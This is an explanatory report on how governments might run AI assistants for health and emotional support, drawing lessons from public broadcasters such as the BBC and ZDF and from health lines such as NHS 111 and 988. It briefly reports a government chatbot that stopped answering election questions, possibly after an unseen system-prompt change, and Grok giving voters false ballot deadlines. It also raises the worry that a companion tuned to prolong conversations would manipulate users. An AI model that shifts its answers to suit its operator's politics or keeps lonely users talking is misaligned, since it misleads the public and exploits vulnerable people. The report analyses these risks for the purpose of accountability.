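# Governing government-provided AI assistants for health and emotional support: lessons from public broadcasters and health lines

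## What government-provided AI assistants are and what already exists

A government-provided AI assistant is a conversational AI system that a public body pays for and offers to the public, regardless of who built the underlying model. People type or talk to it in ordinary language, and a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text, writes the reply. Britain, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States all have at least one. Some look up tax rules, while others phone old people who live alone and ask how they slept.

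The definition depends on who offers the service, because governments often get the model from a company, the supplier. The British government's GOV.UK Chat runs on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, as Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. Google is a technology partner for America.gov, the portal that the US government opened in September 2026. Both count as government services. A harder case is realfood.gov, the US site for new dietary guidelines. According to Government Executive's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026), the site sends visitors with nutrition questions to Elon Musk's chatbot, which lets them ask a few and then tells them to sign up. Grok falls outside the definition because the government lends it authority but doesn't run it, though a visitor who arrives from a .gov page may not notice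 the difference.

### Four jobs

The narrowest job for a government assistant is to give official information. GOV.UK Chat answers from some 80,000 pages of government guidance and "does not attempt to provide advice", according to the Government Digital Service's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). America.gov draws on more than 29,000 official sources. For now it only informs people, but the government plans to add forms and renewals in 2027 (Oberoi, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, 2026). Ukraine is testing an assistant inside its state services app. The government plans to turn the platform into an independent state-owned enterprise and eventually sell shares in it, according to Biometric Update.

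Directing people to care is a different job, and mistakes in it are more serious. Health services call it triage, which means sorting people by how urgently they need care and which service they need. A new tool in England's NHS App asks about a patient's condition, adapts its questions to the replies, and either points the patient to a family doctor, pharmacy, emergency department or self-care, or passes the details to clinicians. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, every user of the app should have it by April 2028.

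Coaching healthy habits takes repeated contact over weeks or months. Wysa, a chatbot built around cognitive behavioral therapy (a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and action), provides this kind of coaching for mood and anxiety. *Artificial Intelligence and mental health*, a guide from the British charity Mental Health UK, lists Wysa as a tool that the NHS has adopted and recommends chatbots "more as a coach, not a therapist".

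The last job is to offer company or comfort. South Korea's CLOVA CareCall phones older people who live alone, asks about sleep, medicines and mood, and alerts a social worker when an answer suggests a problem. Its supplier, Naver, launched it in 2021 and reported in June 2025 that over half of the country's local governments had adopted it. New York State's Office for the Aging gives older residents ElliQ, a talking tabletop device made by Intuition Robotics. The office had placed roughly 750 of about 900 devices by March 2026, according to Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026), which relayed an Associated Press report.

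Real services combine these jobs. New York announced a program that would use one device for daily check-ins, help with wellness goals and exercise, and contact with family (HomeCare, 2022). A widow told Fortune (2023) that ElliQ gave her "somebody to talk to", and when she fell one day, the device detected her calling out and phoned a neighbor and then her daughter. A CareCall conversation can cover medicines, symptoms and loneliness in a few minutes. Someone who asks a government chatbot about sick pay may go on to describe the illness, and then the despair that came with it, so even an assistant that only gives information needs some plan for the other three jobs.

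### The demand

People turned to commercial chatbots for these needs before most governments offered anything. In the United States, one person in four uses a chatbot for health information, according to a nationally representative West Health-Gallup Center survey of about 5,600 people, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In Britain, GDS cited figures from the communications regulator Ofcom showing that 54% of adults say they use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier.

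The fullest figures on emotional support come from Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. Censuswide polled a nationally representative sample of 2,000 UK adults aged 16 and over between October 27 and November 3, 2025. It found that 37% had used an AI chatbot, regularly or occasionally, to support their mental health or wellbeing, including 64% of people aged 25 to 34 and 15% of those 55 and older. More men (42%) than women (33%) had done so, although men have traditionally been slower to seek help.

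The most common reason for using a chatbot was ease of access, cited by 41% of users. Long waits for mental health care and discomfort about raising the subject with friends or family were each cited by 24%. Most users (66%) found the chatbot very or somewhat beneficial. In the same group, 27% felt less alone, 24% said it helped them manage difficult feelings, and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible mental health crisis. Some users also reported harms. Of all users, 11% said a chatbot had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, such as delusions, 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

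All of these findings are self-reported. Users make up about 740 of the 2,000 respondents, so each 11% is roughly 80 people and the 9% is fewer than 70. The poll had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether chatbots made people worse or those people were already getting worse. Nor can it show whether chatbots prevented a crisis for the 20% who say they did. Even so, if the 9% held for users across the adult population, it would mean well over a million people, and a public body would have to plan for harm on that scale before putting its name on such a service.

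The poll also doesn't show whether people want this help from the state. Most users (66%) had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI, and 29% had used specialized ones such as Wysa. Another 37% of adults, as large a share as had used a chatbot, would not consider using AI for their mental health in future. A health service that replaced its staff with an assistant would turn those people away.

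### Two older institutions

Governments have paid for advice, information and companionship before. The British Broadcasting Company went on air in November 1922 as a private firm owned by radio manufacturers. At the start of 1927, a royal charter turned it into a public corporation, the BBC, funded by a license fee from listeners and with a board to separate ministers from program makers. West Germany's states set up the broadcasters that formed ARD in 1950 and added a second national channel, ZDF, in the early 1960s. The United States passed its Public Broadcasting Act in 1967, and Congress cancelled the federal funding in 2025. Such bodies are called public service media, meaning broadcasters and online services that receive public funding for public purposes and are meant to be independent of government. They have always provided health advice, and for many people who live alone, a familiar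 voice on the radio has also been company.

Health lines, which are newer than public broadcasters, are phone, text or online services, run or funded by the state, that give health advice or crisis support and direct people to care. NHS Direct opened in three parts of England in March 1998, with nurses answering calls, and covered the whole country by the end of 2000. The NHS began trials of a simpler number, 111, in 2010, and closed NHS Direct in 2014. On 111, a caller usually speaks first to a trained call handler without a clinical qualification, who works through a software questionnaire and passes harder cases to a nurse or doctor. In the United States, Congress chose 988 as the national number for suicidal and mental health crises in 2020, and the line opened in July 2022. Federal money supports the network, and about 200 local centers answer the calls. Critics of chatbots also refer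 people to health lines. Mental Health UK's guide, for example, tells anyone in Britain distressed by an AI reply to stop using the chatbot and contact a crisis service, such as the mental health option on 111.

Public broadcasters and health lines have both had to solve problems of independence, remit, quality and accountability. Independence is a problem because whoever pays for a service can put pressure on it. A remit is the written statement of what a public service must do, may do and may not do. In July 2025 the US government changed the remit of the 988 line by closing the option that had connected young LGBT callers to specially trained counselors, and the change took effect within weeks. Quality depends on both rules and checks. The BBC has editorial guidelines on accuracy and impartiality, while a health line works under clinical governance, the system a health service uses to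 check, record and correct the safety and quality of its care. Accountability covers who must explain a failure, and to whom.

Accountability for government AI is weak in most countries. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed 135 countries in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* and found that fewer than one in five require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. Only 28 have independent oversight bodies. Unlike a broadcaster, which cannot hide that it is broadcasting, a ministry in most of these countries may put an AI system between itself and the public without having to disclose it.

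### What an assistant changes

Nobody designed public broadcasters' charters or nurses' phone lines with chatbots in mind, so any lessons for AI have to be inferred, allowing for some real differences.

A broadcaster sends the same program to everybody, so anyone can hear it and dispute what it said. A health line talks to people in private, but each member of staff can take only one call at a time. An AI assistant is as private as a health line and can reach nearly as many people as a broadcast. ICT&Health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026) estimates that a daily five-minute call to each of the 3.76 million Dutch residents aged 65 or over would take about 313,000 hours a day. If one worker can manage five hours of calls a day, the service would need about 63,000 full-time staff and a wage bill of some €3.2 billion a year. Software can hold these conversations in parallel and leave staff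 only the cases that need a person. But because outsiders can't hear the conversations, a slanted or mistaken answer can go out thousands of times before anyone sees a pattern, unless the operator keeps records and lets somebody examine them.

Unlike a radio, an AI assistant can also remember the person using it. Health lines keep call records, but callers often reach a stranger who knows only what is in the file. A chatbot with memory can bring up a user's bad night last month without being asked, which is much of what makes it feel like company. Operators choose how much an assistant remembers. GOV.UK Chat tells people not to share personal information and filters out what they share anyway. This is sensible for questions about driving licenses, but a companion needs personal information to be useful.

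A government assistant is also easy to change. Most assistants follow a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator that applies to every conversation and that users usually can't see. Rewriting a few lines of it can alter the answers everyone gets, without retraining staff or needing any employee to agree to read a new script. America.gov's chatbot may be an example. According to an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), on launch day, September 29, the chatbot answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election by citing official assessments that found none large enough to change the outcome. A day later it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." It continued to contradict President Trump's claims about inflation.

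It is unknown whether anyone had edited it, and the White House did not immediately comment. Lotz (2026) found in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that on September 30 some users were still getting answers while others got refusals. A change still spreading through the system could explain this, but so could the ordinary tendency of language models to answer the same question differently from one time to the next. An outsider cannot tell which it was, whereas a broadcast program that drops a subject does so in public.

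The same central control can also correct errors. Fortune (2024) reported that in August 2024 five US secretaries of state, who oversee elections in their states, complained that Grok had given voters false information about ballot deadlines. X, which ran the chatbot, changed it to direct people to Vote.gov before answering election questions. To make a similar change on a phone line, managers would have had to reach every call handler.

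An assistant's answers can also change without anyone editing the assistant. America.gov promises answers only from official sources, and Gounder (2026) pointed out in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that its health sources include agencies run by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. If an agency rewrites its page on vaccines, the chatbot's answer can change even though the system prompt stays the same.

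### Three views and five questions

There are three competing views on who should provide such assistants. In the corporation model, a chartered public body would run the assistant, and government would fund the body but not direct its daily decisions. In the health-line model, the health service or a contractor would run it under clinical rules. In the regulate-only model, the state would set rules for private assistants without providing one of its own.

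The three views differ on five questions: whether an assistant can stay independent of the government that pays for it, what it should be allowed to do, who decides what counts as a good answer, whether people's conversations will stay confidential, and who is accountable when it causes harm. All three also depend on whether such services help the people who use them.

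## The case for an independent public corporation

People have reasons to distrust both a ministry and a company as a source of vaccine advice or late-night emotional support. A ministry may want to protect its policies, and a company may want to hold users' attention. Supporters of the corporation model want a provider that is neither. They were thinking about AI in general, and none of them designed a service for emotional support, so it is uncertain how well the model suits that purpose.

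### A BBC for AI

Brandon Jackson offers the most concrete plan, a "British AI Corporation", in an essay collection by Krasodomski, Jones and colleagues (2024) for Chatham House, a London policy institute. Jackson argues that new technology raises productivity only once people trust it enough to use it every day, and that neither the state nor the companies had earned that trust. Polls cited in the essay found that 18% of Britons were optimistic about AI, 18% trusted technology companies to build it responsibly, and 14% trusted the government to regulate it responsibly. The state had also damaged its standing by leaving technical work to contractors. Post Office accounting software from Fujitsu had shown false shortfalls that helped convict hundreds of innocent branch managers. The NHS had awarded a data contract worth up to £330 million to a group led by the American company Palantir, despite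 objections from doctors' organizations.

Jackson takes radio as the precedent. In the early 1920s, British officials wanted a radio industry like America's but were wary of its commercial culture. The young BBC took a cut of the price of every radio set, so it had to broadcast things that made people want one. Its first director-general, John Reith, added the higher aim of bringing the best of human knowledge into as many homes as possible.

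The new corporation would have a charter with a mission to "build AI systems in the public interest that strengthen fairness, honesty and creativity". The government would put in about £250 million at the start, which Jackson expects would pay for hundreds of experts at market rates for several years. It would also give the corporation preferential access to public supercomputers, as long as the corporation kept to its mission. Later, most of the corporation's income would come from use of its products and little from the state. The license fee brings the BBC roughly fifteen times that initial £250 million every year.

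Jackson wants this body to make its decisions in the open, including which problems it works on and which values its answers reflect, and to admit its mistakes. It would pay cultural institutions for their data. It would also compete for government contracts, so that the software a department needs becomes "shared infrastructure owned by the public". If a feature turned out to make life less fair, the corporation could raise its price or switch it off. The power to switch features off would matter a good deal for an AI companion. If a private firm found that its most popular feature made lonely users withdraw from other people, it would lose money by removing it. A corporation without shareholders would lose less, though how much less would depend on its sources of income.

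### The wider argument for public AI

Jackson's plan is part of a broader movement for what the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders named "public AI". The Public AI Network (2024), a group of researchers and technologists, defines it as AI that everyone can use free or at cost, that the public ultimately controls, and whose funding and ownership keep private interests from taking it over later. The Network's example of such an institution is the BBC, whose public mission has let it solve problems that a profit-seeking firm would have ignored. Public control also includes deciding not to build harmful features, and the Network suggests rules that keep users' information from advertisers. Its proposal closest to health is a public "Doctor AI" that would extend medical advice to people who have little access to it.

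Supporters of public AI think regulation alone is too weak. The Network argues that regulation lets a society slow the development of AI but not direct it. The economists Andrew Graham and Gavyn Davies made the same point about broadcasting in a 1997 defense of the BBC: "rules can only stop the undesirable, they cannot promote the desirable". Jay quotes them in *The Possibilities of a ‘Public Service’ Intervention to Support a Good Digital Society* to argue for a public service approach to digital technology. The argument also applies well to loneliness. A rule can forbid a companion app from manipulating a widow, but it can't make a company serve her if she has no money or speaks a minority language.

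One objection is that governments run technology projects badly and that interested parties capture them. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, call this a valid concern and answer it with successes such as GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. These examples show that public bodies can do hard technical work, but they show little about whether those bodies can stay independent of government. GPS belongs to the US military, and Hubble, unlike an AI assistant, never has to answer citizens' questions about the government that funds it.

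Supporters also disagree about how far the provider should stand from the government. In *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) call for a federal agency, the Centers for AI Services, about the size of the US standards agency NIST, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. They see political oversight as an advantage over the market. They also warn that essential technologies "cannot be uprooted and replanted every four to eight years", but they propose no mechanism to prevent this, and an agency that answers to the president is not at arm's length from the government. Their plan might not cover a companion, since the agency would build general models and perhaps a basic chatbot, and leave customized assistants to private firms.

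A year after the Chatham House essay, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) argued in *Airbus for AI* that middle-sized countries can't compete alone. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, had less than 4% of the chatbot market even in France. They propose a jointly owned Public AI Company, modeled on Airbus, which would build models that a body in each country would adapt and run. They warn that governments will push for their own national firms, and they would guard against this with a clear product mission and no permanent national quotas. Joint ownership should make it harder for any one government to tamper with the shared model. But each national body would still write the instructions for its own country's assistant, so a minister who wanted different answers would first try to change those instructions.

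The movement is small. Jackson and Joshua Tan wrote the Airbus plan with two others, and Tan also led the 2026 paper and works with the Public AI Network. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker support than agreement among four separate groups would be.

### Apertus, a publicly built model

Public institutions can already build their own language models. EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, released one called Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They trained it on a public supercomputer in Lugano and published its training data, its code, the principles they used to shape its answers, and its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). An outside auditor can therefore inspect what went into Apertus, which is usually impossible when a government rents a closed commercial model.

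ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) also released version 1.5 of the model in July and plan regular updates. The new version accepts images and sound, and the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* describes its performance as comparable to that of other models of similar size. In March 2026 the team announced that an adapted version was in use for in-house translation in the canton of Ticino. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, counted more than four million downloads and found real uses but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit how well it competes.

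Apertus is only a model, though, and a public assistant needs much more. At launch, EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS presented it as a building block for other people's chatbots and tools (*Apertus*, 2025). Most people who chat with it do so through the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit that coordinates donated computing. For the launch, the utility set aside over 115,000 hours of processor time on 20 computing clusters in at least five countries (Public AI, *With love, from Switzerland*, 2025). Some of the feedback on how people use the model comes from Proton, a private Swiss privacy-software company, which passes on comments that users of its own assistant volunteer (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026).

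Apertus is good evidence that public bodies can build a usable model, open it to inspection and maintain it. It provides no evidence about charters or boards, because universities made it under their ordinary academic freedom and no corporation runs it. Nobody is legally required to keep its chat service open, and a service that phones lonely people every morning could not depend on donated processors.

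### How broadcasters stay at arm's length

Jackson borrows the BBC's charter and mission but doesn't specify who would appoint the corporation's board or who would judge whether it had kept to its mission. The second gap is serious because the corporation's access to public computers would depend on that judgment. If a ministry were the judge, it could cut off access after the assistant gave an answer it disliked. Broadcasting law has detailed rules on such matters, but lawmakers wrote them for programs, so any equivalents for an assistant are inferences.

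The BBC exists under a Royal Charter, granted by the monarch on ministers' advice, that sets out its mission and declares it independent in its output and management. Each Charter lasts for a fixed term, and the present one ends in December 2027, so the government of the day gets to negotiate the next. The British Broadcasting Challenge, the group of media experts and producers behind *Renewing the BBC* (2025), wants to reduce that leverage. It proposes a permanent Charter, with a renewable ten-year agreement about priorities (CAMRI, *Jean Seaton, Steven Barnett contribute to proposal for BBC reform*, 2026). A permanent charter for an AI assistant could name the service's jobs and bar ministers from writing, editing or approving the system prompt. If the charter had to be renewed, the corporation might soften the assistant's answers as each renewal approached, even if nobody asked it to.

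Under the Charter, a Framework Agreement between the BBC and the Culture Secretary sets out the details of funding, duties and regulation. One clause allows the minister to order the BBC, in writing, not to broadcast particular material, and allows the BBC to tell its audience that it has received such an order. A similar rule could easily apply to an AI assistant. A government may sometimes have a good reason to change what an assistant tells people, such as new advice in an epidemic. It could make the request in writing, and the corporation could publish it alongside the current system prompt and a dated list of every change. When America.gov's chatbot stopped answering a question about the 2020 election, nobody outside could tell whether someone had edited it, which they could have checked against a public list of changes.

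Control over an assistant's system prompt depends partly on who makes the appointments. The BBC's board has 14 seats. Ministers choose the chair and the members for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the board chooses the other nine, including the director-general. In an AI corporation built this way, the people who write the system prompt would answer to a chief executive whom the board had hired and ministers could not dismiss. A minister who wanted to change the prompt would have to go through the board and the chief executive, although a government could still pick a friendly chair.

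Germany has a stricter rule. ZDF, the national television broadcaster, has a Television Council that oversees programs and elects the director, and a smaller Administrative Council that supervises spending. Politicians and officials once held about 44% of the seats on the Television Council. In 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court capped members who belong to the state or stand close to it at one third of each body, and ruled that governments may not have a decisive say in choosing the rest. Ministers pick five of the BBC board's 14 members, or 36%, but this share isn't directly comparable with the German cap, which is based on members' ties to the state rather than on who picked them. A minister could give a BBC seat to a loyal business executive who has never held office. An assistant's board would need to limit both the members with close ties to the state and the members picked by ministers.

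Even a well-chosen board is weak if the government can cut off its funding. British ministers set the license fee, but for at least five years at a time, so they can't easily cut it in response to one program. German governments have less freedom. ARD and ZDF submit estimates of their needs to the KEF, a commission of 16 independent experts, one from each state. The KEF checks whether the plans fit the remit and use money economically, but may not judge the programs. It then recommends a monthly charge per household. The state governments and parliaments make the final decision, but the Constitutional Court allows them to depart from the recommendation only on narrow grounds, such as the burden on households, and they must give their reasons. The equivalent for an assistant would be a commission that estimates the cost of computing, staff and human helpers without judging what the assistant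 tells people.

The last protection is a regulator outside both the government and the broadcaster. Ofcom took over as the BBC's external regulator in 2017. According to Jay, it grants licenses with detailed public service obligations to the main British broadcasters, whose leaders also answer to Parliament through annual reports and hearings. A regulator of an assistant would need more access than Ofcom usually does, because it couldn't monitor conversations the way Ofcom can monitor broadcasts. It would have to see the system prompt, run its own test questions on the live service and read a sample of conversations with the names removed.

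Having an existing broadcaster run the assistant would not automatically make it accountable to the public. David Reid, an academic at Liverpool Hope University, has asked the BBC to consider a trusted national AI platform, mainly to improve public understanding of AI, according to the university's *Liverpool Hope academic calls on incoming BBC Director General*. Pranteddu, a doctoral researcher at the Università della Svizzera italiana, compared the AI guidelines of public broadcasters in Switzerland, Germany, Finland and France in 2024. All four had internal checks, but none provided for formal audits, independent review boards or public reporting, even though the broadcasters had decades of experience in answering to the public.

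### Who chooses the supplier

Broadcasting law has no ready rule for dealing with a model supplier, because a broadcaster can make its own programs and most public bodies can't make their own models. If a ministry held the contract, it could replace the model and change thousands of answers without amending the charter or the system prompt. The corporation would therefore have to sign the contract itself. It would also need a realistic alternative to the supplier, or the supplier would gain the kind of control over it that the charter denies to ministers. Companies do withdraw products, and Tan and colleagues note that the Chinese company Alibaba ended free access to its coding tool in April 2026.

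An experiment in Lisbon suggests that there are alternatives to commercial assistants for simple information services. Portugal's government portal, gov.pt, has had a commercial assistant since January 2025 that covers more than 2,300 public services. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, built an alternative on their own machines, using an open model adapted to Portuguese and the same government pages. They put 292 questions to both systems, half short and half set within a longer story. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how closely it matched a correct answer. The local system averaged 4.14 on the short questions and 3.97 on the longer ones, compared with 4.02 and 4.01 for the commercial system.

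The result is a little weaker than it looks. The AI judge was Llama 3.3 70B, from the American company Meta, and it may have favored phrasing like its own because the local system uses a version of the same model. The local system also gave no useful answer to 6% of the questions it should have been able to handle, because it wrongly treated them as outside its subject. The team tested questions about housing applications and archaeological finds, which are a poor test of how an open model would talk to someone in despair. Still, a public body that only needs accurate information from its own pages seems to have a choice of supplier. Meta built the original model, but it can't remotely switch off a copy that runs on a machine in Lisbon.

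### The trouble with income from use

Jackson wants the corporation to get most of its income from use because that would "focus minds on removing barriers to adoption". This suits a tool that helps people fill in forms, because they pay to save time and leave when they are done. With emotional support, the corporation could earn more from people it helps less. If it earned a fixed sum for every minute of conversation, a widower who talked to it for two hours every night would bring in far more than one who talked for ten minutes, joined a walking group and stopped calling.

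The corporation could harm users without anyone intending to. Staff might test two versions of the system prompt, find that people talk longer when each reply ends with a question, and keep that version because it improved the usage figures. Jay reports that many critics blame social media's harms on business models that depend on holding users' attention. Applying this criticism to a public companion is an inference, but the incentive to hold attention would be the same whoever owned the service.

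Charging users a fee would exclude many people who need company or help in a crisis but can't afford to pay, and would drive away others who are unsure whether they deserve help. The health service could pay for each conversation instead, but the government would then be the main customer, and a minister who disliked the assistant's answers could stop paying. Income from use was supposed to make the corporation independent of the state, but it probably wouldn't for this service.

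The BBC's history also gives Jackson's funding model less support than it seems to. The company earned a royalty when a household bought a radio set, but nothing more if the family listened all evening. Those royalties ended within a few years, and the public corporation that began in 1927 was funded by the license fee, which was the same whether a household listened for one hour or fifty.

The most direct reply is to fund the assistant the way the license fee funds the BBC, with a fixed grant for several years that doesn't rise with the number or length of conversations. The difficulty is that each extra conversation uses computing power, whereas an extra listener costs a radio station nothing. In the Lisbon tests, which used a machine with ten graphics processors, people waited up to about 30 seconds for a reply of about 75 words when 100 used it at once, and up to about 90 seconds when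 500 did. A corporation on a fixed budget would be tempted to ration access, shorten conversations or switch to a cheaper and worse model.

A commission like the KEF could handle much of this by forecasting demand, setting the grant accordingly and correcting for errors in the next period. The forecast would be harder than for a broadcaster, since a bad winter or an unexpected wave of publicity could double the number of callers in a month. The commission would also have to make sure that the corporation did not look wasteful when it overspent because more people needed help.

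Advocates of public AI propose other ways to reduce the incentive to prolong conversations. The Public AI Network suggests transparent fees that do little more than cover costs. This removes the profit from long conversations, but managers may still want a larger organization. An appendix to the Airbus plan describes running AI as a public utility, with a regulator allowing the operator an approved return on its computers and data. The operator's income would then depend on the infrastructure it maintains, and much less on how people use it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that such an operator may overinvest, which would be wasteful for a health assistant that can run on a modest open model. Jackson, who proposed income from use, also co-wrote the Airbus plan, and so doesn't treat that income as essential.

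For emotional support, a fixed grant looks like the best of these funding options, with income from use limited to the corporation's other products. It would reduce but not remove the incentive to prolong conversations, because publicly funded bodies still want to show that people use their services. The BBC watches its audience figures closely for this reason. The charter could forbid targets for time spent with the assistant and require the corporation to publish how long people talk to it, but Jackson's proposal includes neither measure.

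## The case for running it as a health line

A charter and a fixed grant could stop ministers interfering with an assistant's answers, but they would not provide a nurse when a user says at three in the morning that she has taken too many tablets. The health-line model treats inviting people to describe their symptoms or despair as a form of care, which health services already have the staff, records and safety rules to provide. There seems to be no manifesto for this model comparable to Jackson's plan for a British AI Corporation, so the case for it has to rest on how health lines work and what the NHS is now building.

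The strongest argument for running the assistant as a health line is escalation, which means passing a conversation to a human helper or an emergency service. An outside corporation could display a crisis number or sign an agreement with a crisis line, but the user would then have to start again with a stranger, and some people in distress would give up. A health service could pass the conversation to a clinician who can see the person's medicines and history, book an appointment for the next morning or send an ambulance.

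Records matter for a similar reason. A man might say on Monday that he is sleeping badly, on Thursday that he has stopped taking his antidepressants, and the next week that he has given away his dog. None of these conversations may sound alarming on its own, but staff who keep notes can connect them. If he dies, an inquiry can use the notes to find out what he said and what he was told.

A corporation could hire nurses, keep records and adopt the health service's safety rules, but it would then be running a second health line beside the one the public already pays for. This argument is weaker for the assistant's other uses. Someone asking when a pension arrives needs none of these things, and an old man who likes to talk about football may not want a clinical record of his conversations.

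### What happens on a 111 call

England's 111 line is free and open at all hours. Pope (2017), in *Has the NHS 111 urgent care telephone service been a success?*, used 356 hours of observation at call centers and urgent care centers between 2011 and 2013, and national call data up to July 2016. By then the line was taking over a million calls a month at 44 sites.

A caller in a mental health crisis can now choose an option to reach local mental health staff. Most others speak first to a call handler, who has had some weeks of training and uses NHS Pathways, software that shows one question at a time. The first questions are about immediate threats to life, such as unconsciousness or heavy bleeding. The handler then enters the main symptom, and the software shows questions suited to the patient's age and sex, starting with those about the most dangerous possibilities. Each "no" rules out something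 serious and leads to a less urgent question.

Pathways recommends a level of care rather than a diagnosis. The questions stop when the answers can no longer rule out the need for a certain level of care, and the software then shows a "disposition", a type of care with a time limit, such as an ambulance now or a family doctor within six hours. It also searches a directory of local services for one that can take the patient. In Pope's data, 11.3% of calls led to an ambulance and 8.1% to advice to go to an emergency department. Handlers directed about six in ten callers to a family doctor or other primary care, and told about 15% how to look after themselves.

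Nurses, paramedics and family doctors support the call handlers, often with only one or two on a shift, and about a fifth of calls go to one of them. The NHS wanted to settle every call in a single contact. In early 2014, handlers transferred 58% of the calls that went to a clinician while the caller was still on the line. By July 2016 they transferred only 36% this way, and most of the other callers had to wait for a call back. Only about 38% of those return calls came within ten minutes.

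An AI assistant would reach the same limit much sooner. If it held 100,000 conversations in an evening and found one person in fifty at risk, 2,000 people would need a clinician that night. The health-line model depends on the staff behind the software, and a health service that buys an assistant to save money will be tempted to cut those staff.

The last step is an audit after the call. Each center records its calls, and supervisors regularly listen to a sample of every handler's calls and score them against a fixed list of criteria, such as whether the handler asked the questions as written or followed up on a vague answer. Handlers who score badly get more training or stop taking calls. The audit is fairly easy because Pathways supplies the wording, so a supervisor can hear at once when a handler strays from it.

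A language model writes each reply afresh, so an auditor would have nothing to compare it with and would have to judge whether it was sensible. That takes more skill and leaves more room for disagreement. But software can screen every conversation for warning signs, while supervisors on 111 hear only a small fraction of the calls. A health service that used software to choose conversations for clinicians to read could probably check an assistant more thoroughly than it now checks its phone line.

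According to Pope, private companies develop and own most software of this kind, but the NHS designed and owns Pathways, which it licenses to the organizations that answer 111 and 999 calls. Clinicians can therefore change a question for the whole country without asking a company. A health service whose assistant ran on a rented model would lose some of that control, because the supplier could change the model.

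### The contracted form: 988

The American 988 line offers similar help through a chain of contracts. SAMHSA, the federal mental health agency, pays a New York nonprofit called Vibrant Emotional Health to administer it. Vibrant runs the national phone, text and chat systems, sets standards for counselors and signs agreements with the local centers, most of which are separate organizations with their own staff and boards. Mobile networks send a call to a center near the caller, and if nobody there picks up in time, a national backup center takes it. Veterans can press 1 to reach a line that the Department of Veterans Affairs runs. States add their own money to the federal funding, in some cases from a small monthly charge on phone bills.

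A 988 counselor listens and asks directly about thoughts of suicide, without reading from anything like Pathways. If there is danger, the counselor works out with the caller how to get through the night, including whom to call and what to lock away. Counselors call emergency services in a small minority of cases. Callers don't need a diagnosis, and they call about loneliness or divorce as well as suicide.

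This arrangement would suit an assistant that offers emotional support. A nonprofit could run the software to clinical standards while local centers took the conversations it handed over, and conversations would not automatically go into a medical record. But the centers depend partly on local money, so the human help would vary from state to state. Central contracts also give the government a way to change the service, as it did in 2025 when it ended the option for young LGBT callers.

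### England's move into AI

NHS England announced in July 2026 that the triage tool in the NHS App would reach more than 200,000 patients within a year, ahead of the national rollout. The tool follows the 111 pattern, in which software asks the questions and clinicians provide support. Clow and Hope (2026), in *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion*, say the process will include clinical review. They illustrate it with an invented patient, Alex, 39, who has had a cough for four weeks. Within a few minutes, Alex answers questions in the app, gets a referral for tests and books the appointment. People who prefer to phone can still do so.

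The evidence for the tool comes from one practice, Wealden Ridge in Sussex, which serves 23,000 patients across four sites. During the trial, the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% and patient satisfaction held steady. This shows that patients will use the tool, but the queue would also have shortened if the same requests had arrived online. *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, in the family doctors' magazine Pulse, noted that NHS England had not published how many patients used it, whether demand had moved from phone to app, or whether the practice's total workload fell. Queues and satisfaction also don't measure whether the tool sent people to the right place, which matters most in triage.

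Pulse also reported a Health Foundation survey in which 49% of the public said they would be willing to use the feature. NHS England had earlier defended the tool by saying the money "isn't there" to meet demand for family doctors in other ways. This is an honest reason for automating, but it makes it harder to believe the service will hire enough clinicians to take the difficult cases.

Mental health is the next step, but the plans are less settled. In June 2025 the health department said people would be able to refer themselves for talking therapies through the app and get support there at any hour. According to Digital Health's *NHS App could offer AI-driven mental health support* (2025), this could include "AI-driven virtual support" as the first point of contact. The government's 10 Year Health Plan promised virtual therapists for mild or moderate needs, according to UKCP's summary,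 *Government announces 10 Year Health Plan*. That December, health minister Zubir Ahmed described a smaller role, telling Parliament that AI tools would complement counselors and not replace them (*Mental Health Services*, 2025). The tasks he listed were administrative rather than therapeutic: managing appointments, answering basic queries, updating notes and booking sessions.

So far, the NHS's digital tools for mental health mostly help people reach care. Ahmed (2026), in *Mental Health Services*, reported in February that patients of eight NHS trusts could manage mental health appointments in the NHS app and that 18 more trusts had funding to follow. The NHS had also improved the route from the 111 website to Talking Therapies, its free service for anxiety and depression. AI has advanced furthest in referrals to that service. According to NHS Providers' *Demystifying clinical AI in mental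 health* (2026), a tool called Limbic Access takes people through self-referral and uses their answers to choose which of six anxiety questionnaires they should fill in. A therapist then has better information at the first appointment. None of these tools offers conversation to somebody awake at night, so England has not yet tested the health-line model on the use for which its supporters would most need evidence.

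### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

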